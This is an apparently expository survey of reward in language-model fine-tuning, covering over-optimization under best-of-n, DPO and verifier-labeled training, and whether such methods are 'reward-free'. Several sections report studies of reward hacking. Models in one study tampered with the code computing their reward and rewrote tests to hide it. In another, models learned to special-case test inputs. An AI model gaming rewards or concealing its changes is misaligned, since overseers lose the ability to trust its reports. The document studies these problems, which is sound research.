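Best-of-n sampling can over-optimize a proxy reward even though it changes no model parameters, so over-optimization does not require an RL loop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) confirmed this with proxies trained on preferences from a known true reward. As n increased, the true reward of the selected response rose and then fell in some settings, and fell from the start in others. The rise and fall was more pronounced when the proxy was trained on noisy labels or little data. Rejection sampling trains a model to reproduce the selected responses, including those the proxy overrated.

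How much a filter amplifies a mistake depends on its rule for keeping responses. Suppose a model's answers to a prompt are correct 40% of the time and wrong 59% of the time, and the remaining 1% are hacks that fool the checker. A pass-or-fail check accepts the hacks along with the correct answers. A graded scorer gives the hacks the highest score of all. With ideal training, the share of hacks in the model's output is:

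| Rule for keeping samples | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Every response that passes | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Best of 4 by score | 3.9% | 47% |
| Best of 64 by score | 47% | nearly 100% |

The pass-or-fail filter removes the wrong answers, which raises the share of hacks to 1 in 41, but it does not favor hacks over correct answers. The graded filter picks a hack whenever a batch contains one. Three rounds of best-of-4 select as strongly as one round of best-of-64, because 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

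### Over-optimization in DPO

A DPO-trained model is always optimal for its own log-ratio reward, so it cannot over-optimize a fixed score the way an RL policy can. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that reward hacking is not well defined for methods like DPO. They instead studied how quality changes as a model moves away from its reference model.

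They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Besides DPO, they used IPO and SLiC, two methods that apply different loss functions to the same difference in log ratios. They ran each method with seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the data set. For all three methods, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence from the reference model and then fell. Models with a loose constraint did best after 25% of the training data and then got worse. The models had not yet seen any pair twice, so memorizing repeated examples cannot explain the decline.

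A formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RL also describes these results:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here R is the quality measure, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting height at e times that distance. It fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the data do not favor the RL curve over that quadratic.

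The similar curves may have different causes. In RLHF, the policy learns to produce responses that a fixed reward model overrates. DPO has no such model, but its loss does not determine how much probability goes to responses outside the labeled pairs, which also allows likelihood displacement. In a toy problem with a single labeled pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data.

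The usual training statistics did not predict the problem. For DPO and SLiC, the log ratio's accuracy in ranking pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. The severity of the problem did depend on the loss function, since IPO stayed closer to the reference model and the largest IPO model showed almost no decline. These models are small by current standards, but a related fault has since appeared in newer models trained with verifier-labeled DPO.

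### Verifiers that help on one task and harm on another

Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, trained vision-language models on questions about images. For each question, the model wrote four answers, and a stronger model, the verifier, scored them without seeing the correct answer. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the winner and loser of a DPO pair. Lin tested each trained model on the training questions and on held-out questions. The MathVista result comes from one combination of model and verifier, and the MMMU results are averages over six combinations.

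| Benchmark and source of labels | Change on training questions | Change on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista, verifier | +9.6 points | +8.0 points |
| MMMU, verifier | +3.5 points | −1.4 points |
| MMMU, verifier, confident winners only | +5.9 points | +1.0 point |
| MMMU, correct answers | +6.7 points | +0.8 points |

A developer who validated the verifier on MathVista and tracked accuracy on the MMMU training questions would have seen good results on both while the model got worse at new questions, which Lin calls "silent negative transfer". The average decline is small for a test set of 200 questions, and most configurations were trained only once. The benefit of keeping only confident winners is better supported, because that version beat the unfiltered one on held-out questions in all six pairings.

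In one pairing, only 41% of the winners were correct. In 12% of the pairs, the labels were reversed, with a wrong answer marked as better than a right one, and the rest paired two wrong answers. At the start of DPO training, a reversed pair produces exactly the opposite update from the same pair labeled correctly. Its influence grows as the model improves, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the log-ratio reward ranks in the opposite order from their labels. Keeping only the winners that the verifier scored at 0.9 or above raised the share of correct winners to 64% and cut reversals to under 5%.

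Real errors are not random, so they can change the direction of the average update. Random reversals at a 12% rate would only shorten it, by 24%. For another pairing, Lin measured the cosine between each update and the direction that would have improved held-out performance, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. The cosine was 0.31 with correct labels and −0.13 with the verifier's labels.

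Bad verdicts explain only part of the failure. Even correct labels added just 0.8 points on held-out questions, so most of what the model learned from the MMMU training questions did not carry over to new ones. This is a looser form of over-optimization than what Gao and colleagues measured, because true accuracy on the training questions improved.

### Reward tampering after expert iteration

*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Denison et al., Anthropic, 2024) tests whether models that learn small ways of gaming a reward go on to larger ones. The models trained on a sequence of tasks with exploitable rewards, starting with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A final task, which no model had trained on, gave the model access to the code that computed its own reward.

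Some runs used expert iteration, so the models learned by imitating their own highest-scoring attempts. After the full training sequence, the models tampered with their reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts at the final task, and in 7 of those they also rewrote tests to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered. Training the models further not to game the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

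The rate is only about 0.14%, but it shows that a learned tendency to game rewards can spread to new tasks when the training step is plain imitation. The verdicts are an obvious source of the problem, since the early tasks gave high rewards for gaming. A 2025 experiment tested whether a model could learn to hack even if every example it trained on was honest.

### Hacking learned from honest examples

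*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a coding task in which one of the test cases shown to the model is wrong. A program can pass every test only by treating that input as a special case, which counts as a hack. When told to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, GPT-4o-mini hacked 28% of the time. The experimenters sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and discarded any hacks that remained. A language model judged the solutions, and a manual check caught two or three hacks it had missed. The final dataset had 146 examples.

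Before fine-tuning on these examples, the experimenters removed the instruction to pass the tests no matter what. The trained model hacked significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When they left the instruction in place during training, hacking fell.

The filter classified the responses correctly, but as with any selected demonstrations, the log-ratio reward also depends on where the responses came from. Here the same model generated them with an instruction in its prompt that was removed before training. Training therefore also rewarded whatever the instruction made more likely, including reasoning about how to pass the tests. Half of the kept examples mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them, although the code that followed was honest.

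A model that fitted the data perfectly would never hack, because the data contain no hacks. With 146 examples, it may pick up the reasoning more readily than the honest conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that the model hacks only after reasoning about the tests, and then half the time:

| Situation | Reasons about passing tests | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, before training | 10% | 5% |
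| Prompt that encourages hacking | 56% | 28% |
| Examples kept for training | 39% | 0% |
| Ordinary prompt, if training changes only how often the model reasons about tests | 39% | 19% |

By the same arithmetic, a model that already reasons about the tests 90% of the time, and so hacks 45% of the time, would also end at 19%. This fits the finding that the examples raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. Every model still hacked more than it did when the instruction stayed in the training prompt.

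Training on the code without the reasoning would test this explanation directly, but the post does not include that experiment. The post covers one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the experimenters say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Still, the result means that checking every output correctly is not enough if the samples come from a different prompt.

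### Why a reward model helps when it adds no information

Methods that use the same verdicts can also differ in ways that the shared word "reward" obscures. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) begins with an argument that a separate reward model should be useless. The reward model learns what people prefer only from the preference data, and by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about their source. New samples from the policy contain no new human judgments either. The paper proves that RLHF and DPO have the same solutions if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and training is exact.

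Its experiments on Reddit summaries found a gap anyway. All the models of a given size learned from the same human comparisons and started from the same SFT model. For the "online" versions, the current model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new DPO pair. The reward model had the same architecture as the policy, apart from an added output layer. GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries:

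| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the original pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, with a second pass | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Every run used the DPO loss, so the gap cannot come from PPO or the size of the rewards. Swamy and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that judging a summary takes a simpler rule than writing one. A network can learn a simple rule from fewer examples, and RL then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules. DPO has to find a good policy directly, among many more possibilities. The data processing inequality limits how much information the comparisons contain, but it doesn't guarantee that a training method will extract all of it.

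Other results support the first step. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a large one did. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the gap would disappear if judging became as hard as writing. When they tried two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. It gave no improvement when they scored summaries by word overlap with a hidden human summary.

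Both tests are also compatible with Razin and colleagues' explanation that log ratios depend too much on wording, because two-word summaries leave less room for paraphrase and a word-overlap score depends on exact wording. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that the gap exists than they do about its cause.

### Fresh samples and forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the choice of algorithm also affects how much a model forgets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions or tool use, using either SFT on outside demonstrations or GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. The RL models kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost much more.

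The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. Regardless of training method, it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-labeling problem. In the image problem, any even digit was a correct label for an even digit, so many policies were perfectly accurate. RL tended to find one close to the original model, whereas the labels used in SFT determined which policy it learned.

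The advantage could come from on-policy sampling or learning from failures. To separate these explanations, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal included a policy gradient method with rewards of 1 and 0, which samples from the current model but ignores failures. Like GRPO, it improved performance on the new task while keeping the model closer to the original than the offline methods did. This points to on-policy sampling, whereas Lai and colleagues credited learning from failures in a 2025 paper.

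A reward of 1 or 0 on fresh samples is the selection reward, so filtering a model's own responses should also cause little forgetting. Suppose a check always gives the same verdict on the same response and the reference model passes with probability p̄. For any policy π that writes only passing responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})+\log\frac{1}{\bar p}$$

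where π_new is the result of one ideal round of filtering. The first term on the right is zero only when π equals π_new, so ideal filtering gives the closest fully successful policy to the reference model. In the image problem, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the KL divergence forgot even less than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. Forgetting therefore depends on which responses the model trains on, and a supervised loss can avoid it.

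### Learning from correct answers and learning from scores

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compare "verifier-based" training with "verifier-free" training, which they also call reward-free. Their reward is higher the earlier a response reaches the correct answer. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a response that reaches it after 100 tokens scores about 900 points, and one that takes 900 tokens scores about 100.

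The verifier-free learner imitates n correct solutions from an expert policy that stays near the base model. The verifier-based learner has no access to the expert, but gets scores for n of the base model's responses. With a budget of H tokens, the imitator's worst-case shortfall is at least proportional to H/√n, while the verifier-based learner's is at most proportional to H/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. If n grows in proportion to H, the imitator's shortfall grows like √H and the verifier-based learner's stays roughly constant.

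The result requires that the base model's rewards on a problem vary widely and that the model have a reasonable chance of writing a response that scores above its own average. Setlur and colleagues found that common models meet both conditions. In their math experiments with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, imitation did worse when the base model's solutions were more varied, and the gap grew with the token budget.

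The label "verifier-free" is misleading, however, because one way to obtain the expert's solutions is to sample from the base model and keep the correct ones. This requires checking the answers, so by the definition used for the other methods it is training with a selection reward. The theorem compares imitating correct solutions with learning from graded scores on both good and bad responses. A correctness filter gives the 100-token and 900-token solutions the same reward of 1, and the imitator learns to produce both. The imitator is at a disadvantage partly because this reward is coarser than the graded scores.

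### Faults of the verdict and faults of the algorithm

Keeping the algorithm fixed and changing only the verdicts shows which faults come from the verdicts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) does this for a model that explains a decision by citing the features behind it. With an exact reward, 150 policy-gradient steps raised the true score from 0.731 to 0.871. With a weaker verifier that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. A third verifier checked only the outcome. It gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, and the true score ended at 0.714.

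Padding would also pass a filter that used the sufficiency check, so SFT on the kept explanations would favor it too. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme case of a verdict that misses the goal. Rewarding only the format of answers to questions about charts raised the reward by a factor of 4.7 and accuracy by a factor of 1.1. Any method that uses a verdict with such errors inherits them. The algorithm influences how far the model exploits them, as shown by the difference between keeping every passing response and keeping the highest-scoring one.

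Forgetting comes from the algorithm, because models trained for the same task forget different amounts depending on where their training responses come from. DPO's tendency to move probability to responses nobody has judged also comes from the algorithm. So does the reward hacking that models learn from honest examples, because the verdicts were correct and the fault came from sampling with one prompt and training with another.

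*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that in RL with verifiers, the training record cannot reveal faulty verdicts, even if it includes every response, label, probability and gradient. When a verifier passes an answer, the training run is identical whether that answer is correct or a hack. The same argument applies to a filter, whose record also contains only responses and verdicts. Finding the errors requires judging some of the responses in another way.

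## Whether "can reward be dropped?" has a definite answer

Wrong verdicts can spoil filtering and DPO as well as reinforcement learning. This suggests a general argument that nobody can do without reward:

1. Every so-called reward-free method that improves on its starting model lets verdicts decide which outputs become more probable.
2. Letting verdicts decide this is using a reward.
3. So no so-called reward-free method that improves a model drops reward.

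The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Anyone who rejects it has to find either a method that improves a model without verdicts or a use of verdicts that doesn't amount to a reward.

### Improvement without verdicts

The first premise is false as a claim about every method, because context distillation can improve a model's answers without anyone judging them. It is true of rejection sampling, filtered behavior cloning, expert iteration, STaR and DPO, where a test result, a game result, a known answer or a preference label affects what the model learns to write.

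Unreviewed demonstrations are another case. The skilled demonstrator in the earlier example gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A model that copies her passes the check 71% of the time instead of 43%, even if she submits every first attempt and nobody reviews them.

If a defender of the premise counts earlier verdicts, the premise becomes true of almost any training on human writing and does not help us understand particular fine-tuning methods. Earlier verdicts could include the human preferences from which the model may have learned to follow instructions, or the corrections the demonstrator may have received from her teachers. By the same reasoning, ordinary pretraining also uses verdicts, because editors selected some of the text.

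A model can also improve by luck. Suppose a developer picks training answers by rolling a die, with equal chances for A, B and C. Ideal SFT then gives each answer a probability of one third, and the pass rate rises from 0.43 to 0.53 because the model's most likely answer was its worst. On a question where the most likely answer was the best, the same training would lower the pass rate. Limiting the premise to methods that reliably improve models would exclude the die, but not good instructions or skilled demonstrators.

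In self-distillation, the teacher copy of the model sees a worked solution in its prompt. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Ichihara and colleagues that much of the gain remained when this solution was for a different problem, even if it contained deliberate errors. The gain therefore did not depend entirely on information about the right answer.

### How much counts as a reward

The second premise is easiest to defend for pass-or-fail verdicts, because the first SFT step on fresh, filtered samples follows the policy gradient for the selection reward.

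Comparisons are harder to convert into a reward function. If raters prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, each in two out of three comparisons, no reward function can match all three preferences. If each pair comes up equally often, every answer wins half of its comparisons, so the best-fitting rewards are all equal and ideal DPO leaves the model unchanged.

The premise also covers much that people would not normally call reward. A program that deletes repeated responses or text in the wrong language affects which outputs become more probable, and so does an editor who corrects a date. There is some case for calling all of this reward, since a developer could reward correct dates or the right language in an RL run. But then most carefully prepared data sets would involve a reward, including many that developers use for ordinary SFT.

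### A reward for every pair of models

The log-ratio reward is broader still, because it requires no verdicts. Let π₁ be a model before training and π₂ the model afterwards, and suppose that they give positive probability to the same responses. For any β above zero, define the reward as r(x, y) = β log(π₂(y|x)/π₁(y|x)). For any policy π, the KL-penalized objective with π₁ as the reference model is then

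$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_2)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The objective is therefore highest exactly when π equals π₂. The proof doesn't depend on how π₂ came about.

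With β = 1, the model trained on answers picked by rolling a die is the exact optimum for a reward of −0.41 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.51 for C. A model trained on random strings of characters is also optimal for a reward that favors random strings. In this sense all fine-tuning has a reward, so having one doesn't distinguish a particular method from any other.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a similar result for tasks with many steps. Their objective adds a bonus for randomness, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a policy that chooses all actions equally often. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any forecast of the future reward from each situation, exactly one reward function makes the policy optimal and the forecast correct. The policy alone therefore determines the reward only up to one free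 number per situation. For example, with one prompt and three answers, the policy supplies two independent probabilities, which are not enough to determine three rewards.

This problem is as old as inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) began by characterizing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Without a KL penalty, these always include a constant reward. With the penalty, a constant reward makes only the reference model optimal. But the penalty also guarantees that every trained model is optimal for some reward function.

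Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider people whose behavior may not serve their goals. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behavior. With a suitable planner, any reward function is compatible with any behavior. They describe three explanations that always fit:

- The reward is zero for everything, and the planner produces the observed behavior whatever the reward.
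- The reward is 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person did and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule these explanations out, because each is only slightly more complex than a description of the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that choosing a sensible explanation requires assumptions about people's values or reasoning that cannot be learned from observation.

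The log-ratio reward resembles the reward of 1 for whatever the person did, since it is high for whatever the trained model does more often than before. But in fine-tuning, unlike in the human case, a developer has the training code, which plays the role of the planner, and can often find out how the data was produced. She therefore doesn't have to infer from the model's behavior alone whether a judgment influenced it.

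### Which reward fits depends on its use

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how far different kinds of data determine a reward function. If a demonstrator always takes the best action, her behavior shows which actions are best but not how much better they are. If she sometimes takes worse actions, and takes them less often the worse they are, the frequencies also show how much worse they are.

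If a rater chooses answer C over B 64% of the time and C over A 82% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model can be used to calculate how far apart the answers' rewards are. Comparisons from a perfectly consistent rater would give only the order of the answers. Noisy comparisons can therefore determine a reward function more precisely than perfect ones, provided there are enough of them and the noise has the form the model assumes.

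The data always leave some ambiguity about the reward function. Skalse and colleagues argue that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Most kinds of data they study are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, but may not be enough if the environment changes. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and we know from the data only that its average reward is 0.5. The reward could be 1 for success and 0 for failure, or −9 for success and 10 for failure. If the action later succeeds 90% of the time, the average becomes 0.9 in the first case and −7.1 in the second.

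Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of outcomes change, an inferred reward of this kind can take any average values in the new environment. A model that only writes text avoids this particular problem, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. An agent may still face it, because its tools or the websites it visits can respond differently after training.

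### Requiring a verdict before the update

Saying that a method uses a reward would be more informative if the definition of reward could exclude some methods. One possible definition requires that a verdict existed before the update, which excludes rewards that exist only as a ratio computed afterwards.

A filter that keeps or discards each response by coin toss fails this condition, because the toss is not a judgment of the response. But the resulting file of kept and discarded responses might look the same as one from a real check, so only someone who knows how the responses were marked can apply the condition.

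If any judgment of a response counts as reward, then a filter that removes responses in the wrong language counts, and so does an edited demonstration. An editor who corrects a date has judged the draft, even though she produces a new text instead of a score.

A filter that removes duplicates is a borderline case. It inspects each response, but it keeps the first copy of an answer and discards identical later ones. A reward function gives the same number to identical responses, so it can't reproduce these individual decisions. It can only represent how often each answer survives. If a model writes 500 As, 300 Bs and 200 Cs, one copy of each remains, so the survival rates are 1 in 500, 1 in 300 and 1 in 200. Training on the three survivors gives the same model as training on answers chosen uniformly at random from A, B and C.

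### Swapping the verdicts

A verdict could exist without affecting the model, for instance when every response passes. This suggests a further condition, that reversing the verdicts would reverse the change in the model. When DPO starts, swapping every pair's labels gives exactly the opposite update. For one ideal round of filtering on the model's own samples, training on the discarded responses instead of the kept ones also moves the model in the opposite direction:

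$$\pi_{\text{kept}}-\pi_{\text{ref}}=-\frac{1-\bar p}{\bar p}\,\big(\pi_{\text{discarded}}-\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here p̄ is the share of samples that the filter keeps. The equation holds because the kept and discarded samples together make up the original distribution. In the three-answer example, training on the passes changes the probabilities of A, B and C by −0.27, +0.05 and +0.22. Training on the failures changes them by +0.20, −0.04 and −0.16.

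The same arithmetic applies to a coin-flip filter. Suppose a batch contains 50 As, 30 Bs and 20 Cs, and the coin happens to keep 28 As, 13 Bs and 9 Cs. Training on these raises A's probability by 0.06, while training on the discarded half lowers it by 0.06. Reversal in a single batch is therefore not evidence of a reward. The condition has to be about the average change over many repetitions, which is zero for the coin but not for the language filter.

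The duplicate filter also meets this stricter version, but barely. Training on the 997 discarded copies would raise A's probability by about 0.0005, whereas training on the data the filter kept lowers it by 0.17.

Edited demonstrations meet the condition only in part. Suppose an editor corrects one date in a 200-word answer. Training on her version raises the probability of the correct date, while training on the original draft would raise the probability of the wrong one. Either would raise the probability of the other 199 words, so only the part of the update that concerns the date would reverse.

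### Ranking new outputs

One could also require the inferred reward to rank new outputs correctly. This would exclude rewards that merely restate what happened in training, but it requires a standard separate from the reward, because every reward function ranks outputs perfectly by its own standard. The reward inferred from a language filter, for example, may distinguish English from French very well but be useless for distinguishing true statements from false ones.

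If the standard is a check with pass rate p(y), ranking is also closely related to whether training worked. For any new prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_2}[p(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_1}[p(y)]=\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_1}\!\left(\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)},\;p(y)\right)$$

The right-hand side is the covariance between a response's pass rate and the probability ratio behind the log-ratio reward. The average pass rate on a new prompt rises exactly when responses with a higher ratio tend to have a higher pass rate. Training on the die's answers meets this condition in the three-answer example. The condition tests only whether the pass rate rises, which can result from skilled demonstrators or luck as well as from verdicts.

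The log ratio can also rank responses well while the model barely improves. In the route-finding experiment by Razin and colleagues, the log ratio ranked nearly every pair correctly, but the model wrote no valid routes.

A score can rank tokens correctly and still be a poor training signal. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with three tokens whose true values are 0, 1 and 2 and whose scores are 0, 1 and 4. Training on these scores would put too much weight on the last token. They prove that a score gives the right relative weight to every small change in the token probabilities only if it equals the true value times a positive constant, plus another constant.

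### Changing the starting model

Cao and colleagues show that observing two agents with the same reward in sufficiently different environments either determines the reward up to a constant or reveals that no single reward fits both. This suggests a more informative test for fine-tuning, in which a developer applies one method to two starting models and checks whether the inferred rewards agree.

Suppose that one starting model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a stronger one gives them 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. With β = 1, an ideal round of training has these log-ratio rewards:

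| Training and starting model | A | B | C | B minus A | C minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by pass rate, weaker model | −0.77 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Filter by pass rate, stronger model | −1.39 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Copy skilled demonstrator, weaker model | −1.61 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| Copy skilled demonstrator, stronger model | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.29 | 0.00 | −0.98 |

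The filter gives the same reward differences in both cases, because its log-ratio reward is the log of the pass rate plus a constant. Ideal SFT on demonstrations has a fixed target distribution, so its inferred reward changes with the starting model. When the starting model already gives the best answer more often than the demonstrator does, copying her makes that answer rarer, and the inferred reward ranks it last.

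This test also distinguishes the duplicate filter from the language filter. Removing duplicates rewards outputs that the current model rarely generates, so the reward depends on the starting model, while the language filter rewards the same language for any starting model.

But the condition is strict. Keeping the best of K samples fails it when the gaps between answers depend on what else the model writes, even if the scores themselves stay the same. The calculation also assumes ideal training. Real networks generalize differently, so two runs of the same filter would not give exactly the same reward.

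### How the methods compare

The table applies the four conditions to the main methods and the four test cases. The entries about swapping refer to the average change, and those about a new starting model assume ideal training.

| Method | Verdict first | Swapping reverses the change | Same reward from another starting model | Ranking of new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, every pass kept | yes | yes | yes | indirect evidence from higher test accuracy |
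| Filtered behavior cloning | yes | relative to imitating all records | only the part due to the filter | depends on the records and the filter |
| Expert iteration in Hex | yes, from simulated games | roughly | not guaranteed | indirect evidence from stronger play |
| STaR with hints | yes | only for unhinted attempts | no | mixed evidence on hints |
| DPO on human comparisons | yes | yes | yes, if comparisons connect all responses | 60% to 66% correct on unfamiliar data |
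| Context distillation | not needed | nothing to swap | no | depends on the instruction |
| Unreviewed demonstrations | not needed | nothing to swap | no | depends on the demonstrator |
| Coin-flip filter | no | no average change | yes, but it is constant | no better than chance |
| Duplicate filter | borderline | barely | no | favors rare answers |
| Language filter | yes | yes | yes | good for language only |
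| Edited demonstration | yes | only for the edited parts | no | depends on the editor and the draft |

Requiring a prior verdict and an average reversal separates rejection sampling and DPO from context distillation and unreviewed demonstrations. It also makes a language filter count as a reward, which seems acceptable because a developer who used the same check in an RL run would call it a reward. The duplicate filter and the edited demonstration remain unclear, and a precise definition would have to stipulate whether they count.

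### "Reward-free" as an engineering label

Someone choosing between PPO and DPO needs to know how many networks to train, whether the system must generate responses during training, and how much tuning to expect. For that choice, "reward-free" is a convenient label. Xu and colleagues apply it to DPO and to two methods that train directly on ranked responses, RRHF and PRO. Specialists are unlikely to conclude from the label that these methods need no preference data. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) describes RRHF and RAFT as alternatives that address PPO's instability and heavy memory use.

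The label "reward-free" leaves out a risk that matters even to engineers. Xu and colleagues warn that although DPO avoids reward modeling, it has "a similar generalization issue", because the policy can learn to favor responses outside the preference data. A developer would therefore be wrong to read "reward-free" as free of reward misspecification. "No separate reward model" would be more accurate for DPO, but it would not fit RAFT, which commonly uses a reward model to select its training data.

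### The case for calling these methods reinforcement learning

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) opens with a definition from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, which describes reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The definition doesn't mention a reward model, a policy gradient or any particular loss, so repeatedly filtering samples to raise a model's pass rate seems to fit it.

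Sun describes RL's central idea as making good actions more probable and bad ones less probable, and notes that supervised learning on a collection of good actions is an easy way to do this. Qin and Springenberg prove that SFT on filtered data raises a lower bound on expected reward. History also supports treating such training as RL, since researchers presented reward-weighted regression and expert iteration as RL algorithms before anyone applied them to large language models.

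However, raising a lower bound is not the same as maximizing the reward, and ideal SFT on one batch can stop well short of the best policy. The name can also distract from differences that have little to do with reward. Sun compares two kinds of imitation, neither of which uses a reward. If a learner trains only on an expert's recorded actions and errs on a fraction ε of decisions, its total errors over T decisions can grow in proportion to T²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations and further mistakes. If an expert also supplies the right action in situations the learner reaches, the bound grows only in proportion to Tε. With 500 decisions and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, T²ε is 25 and Tε is 0.05.

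Turner's own argument concerns what "maximize" implies about the trained model. He argues that in policy-gradient methods such as PPO, reward is a signal that changes the network, and the network need not come to want it. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". He compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that care chiefly about fitness. Similarly, if the goal in a training task is always the only red object, rewarding a model for reaching the goal also selects for reaching red objects.

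Turner adds that a similar lesson applies to the loss in other kinds of training. If so, a filter and a stated reward play the same role, because both affect which behavior the updates strengthen. This is a reason to group them together, but it also means that neither has to describe what the trained model aims for. This is especially relevant to the log-ratio reward, since a model is always exactly optimal for it, but only because the reward describes how the model changed.

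### The case that it is a matter of definition

Researchers have called RAFT both an alternative to traditional RL and the most basic RL algorithm, but they agree on every step of the method. How to classify it depends only on whether "reward" means a separate network, a number in the training loop, a prior verdict or a log ratio, and no further experiment could change the answer once that is specified. On this view, Xu and colleagues are right to call DPO reward-free, and so are Rafailov and colleagues when they call the trained network a secret reward model.

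But some definitions are more useful than others. A definition that gives every pair of models a reward supports no predictions. Requiring a verdict that affects training supports the prediction that systematic errors in the verdicts will show up in the model, as they did when Lin's verifier-labeled DPO lowered accuracy on held-out questions. Agreeing on a definition still leaves many factual questions open, such as whether a separate reward model improves results or how well a log ratio ranks unfamiliar responses.

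### Four questions in place of one

"Can reward be dropped?" combines at least four questions, each of which has a clearer meaning:

- **Can one drop the reward model?** Reading the code and the procedure for preparing the data is usually enough to see whether a method has one.
- **Can one drop the reinforcement learning loop?** Here the issue is whether a model must keep generating responses and learning from their scores during training. The answer may depend on how often a developer has to resample before repeated filtering counts as a loop.
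- **Can one drop verdicts on the model's own outputs?** The training code may not settle this, because a person could have judged the outputs while preparing the data. Verdicts on someone else's demonstrations don't count here, though they may still affect the model.
- **Can one drop any outside standard?** An outside standard is information from beyond the model about which outputs are better, such as a known answer, a rater's preference, an instruction or a skilled person's example.

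The last two are easy to confuse, but a method can have either one without the other. A majority vote among a model's answers produces verdicts on its outputs with no outside standard for the particular question. Context distillation does use an outside standard, the instruction, but produces no verdict on any output.

"Drop" is also ambiguous. It can mean that training still runs, that the model still improves, or that it improves as much as it would have with the dropped part. For example, SFT on a model's own unfiltered samples runs, but its expected first step is zero.
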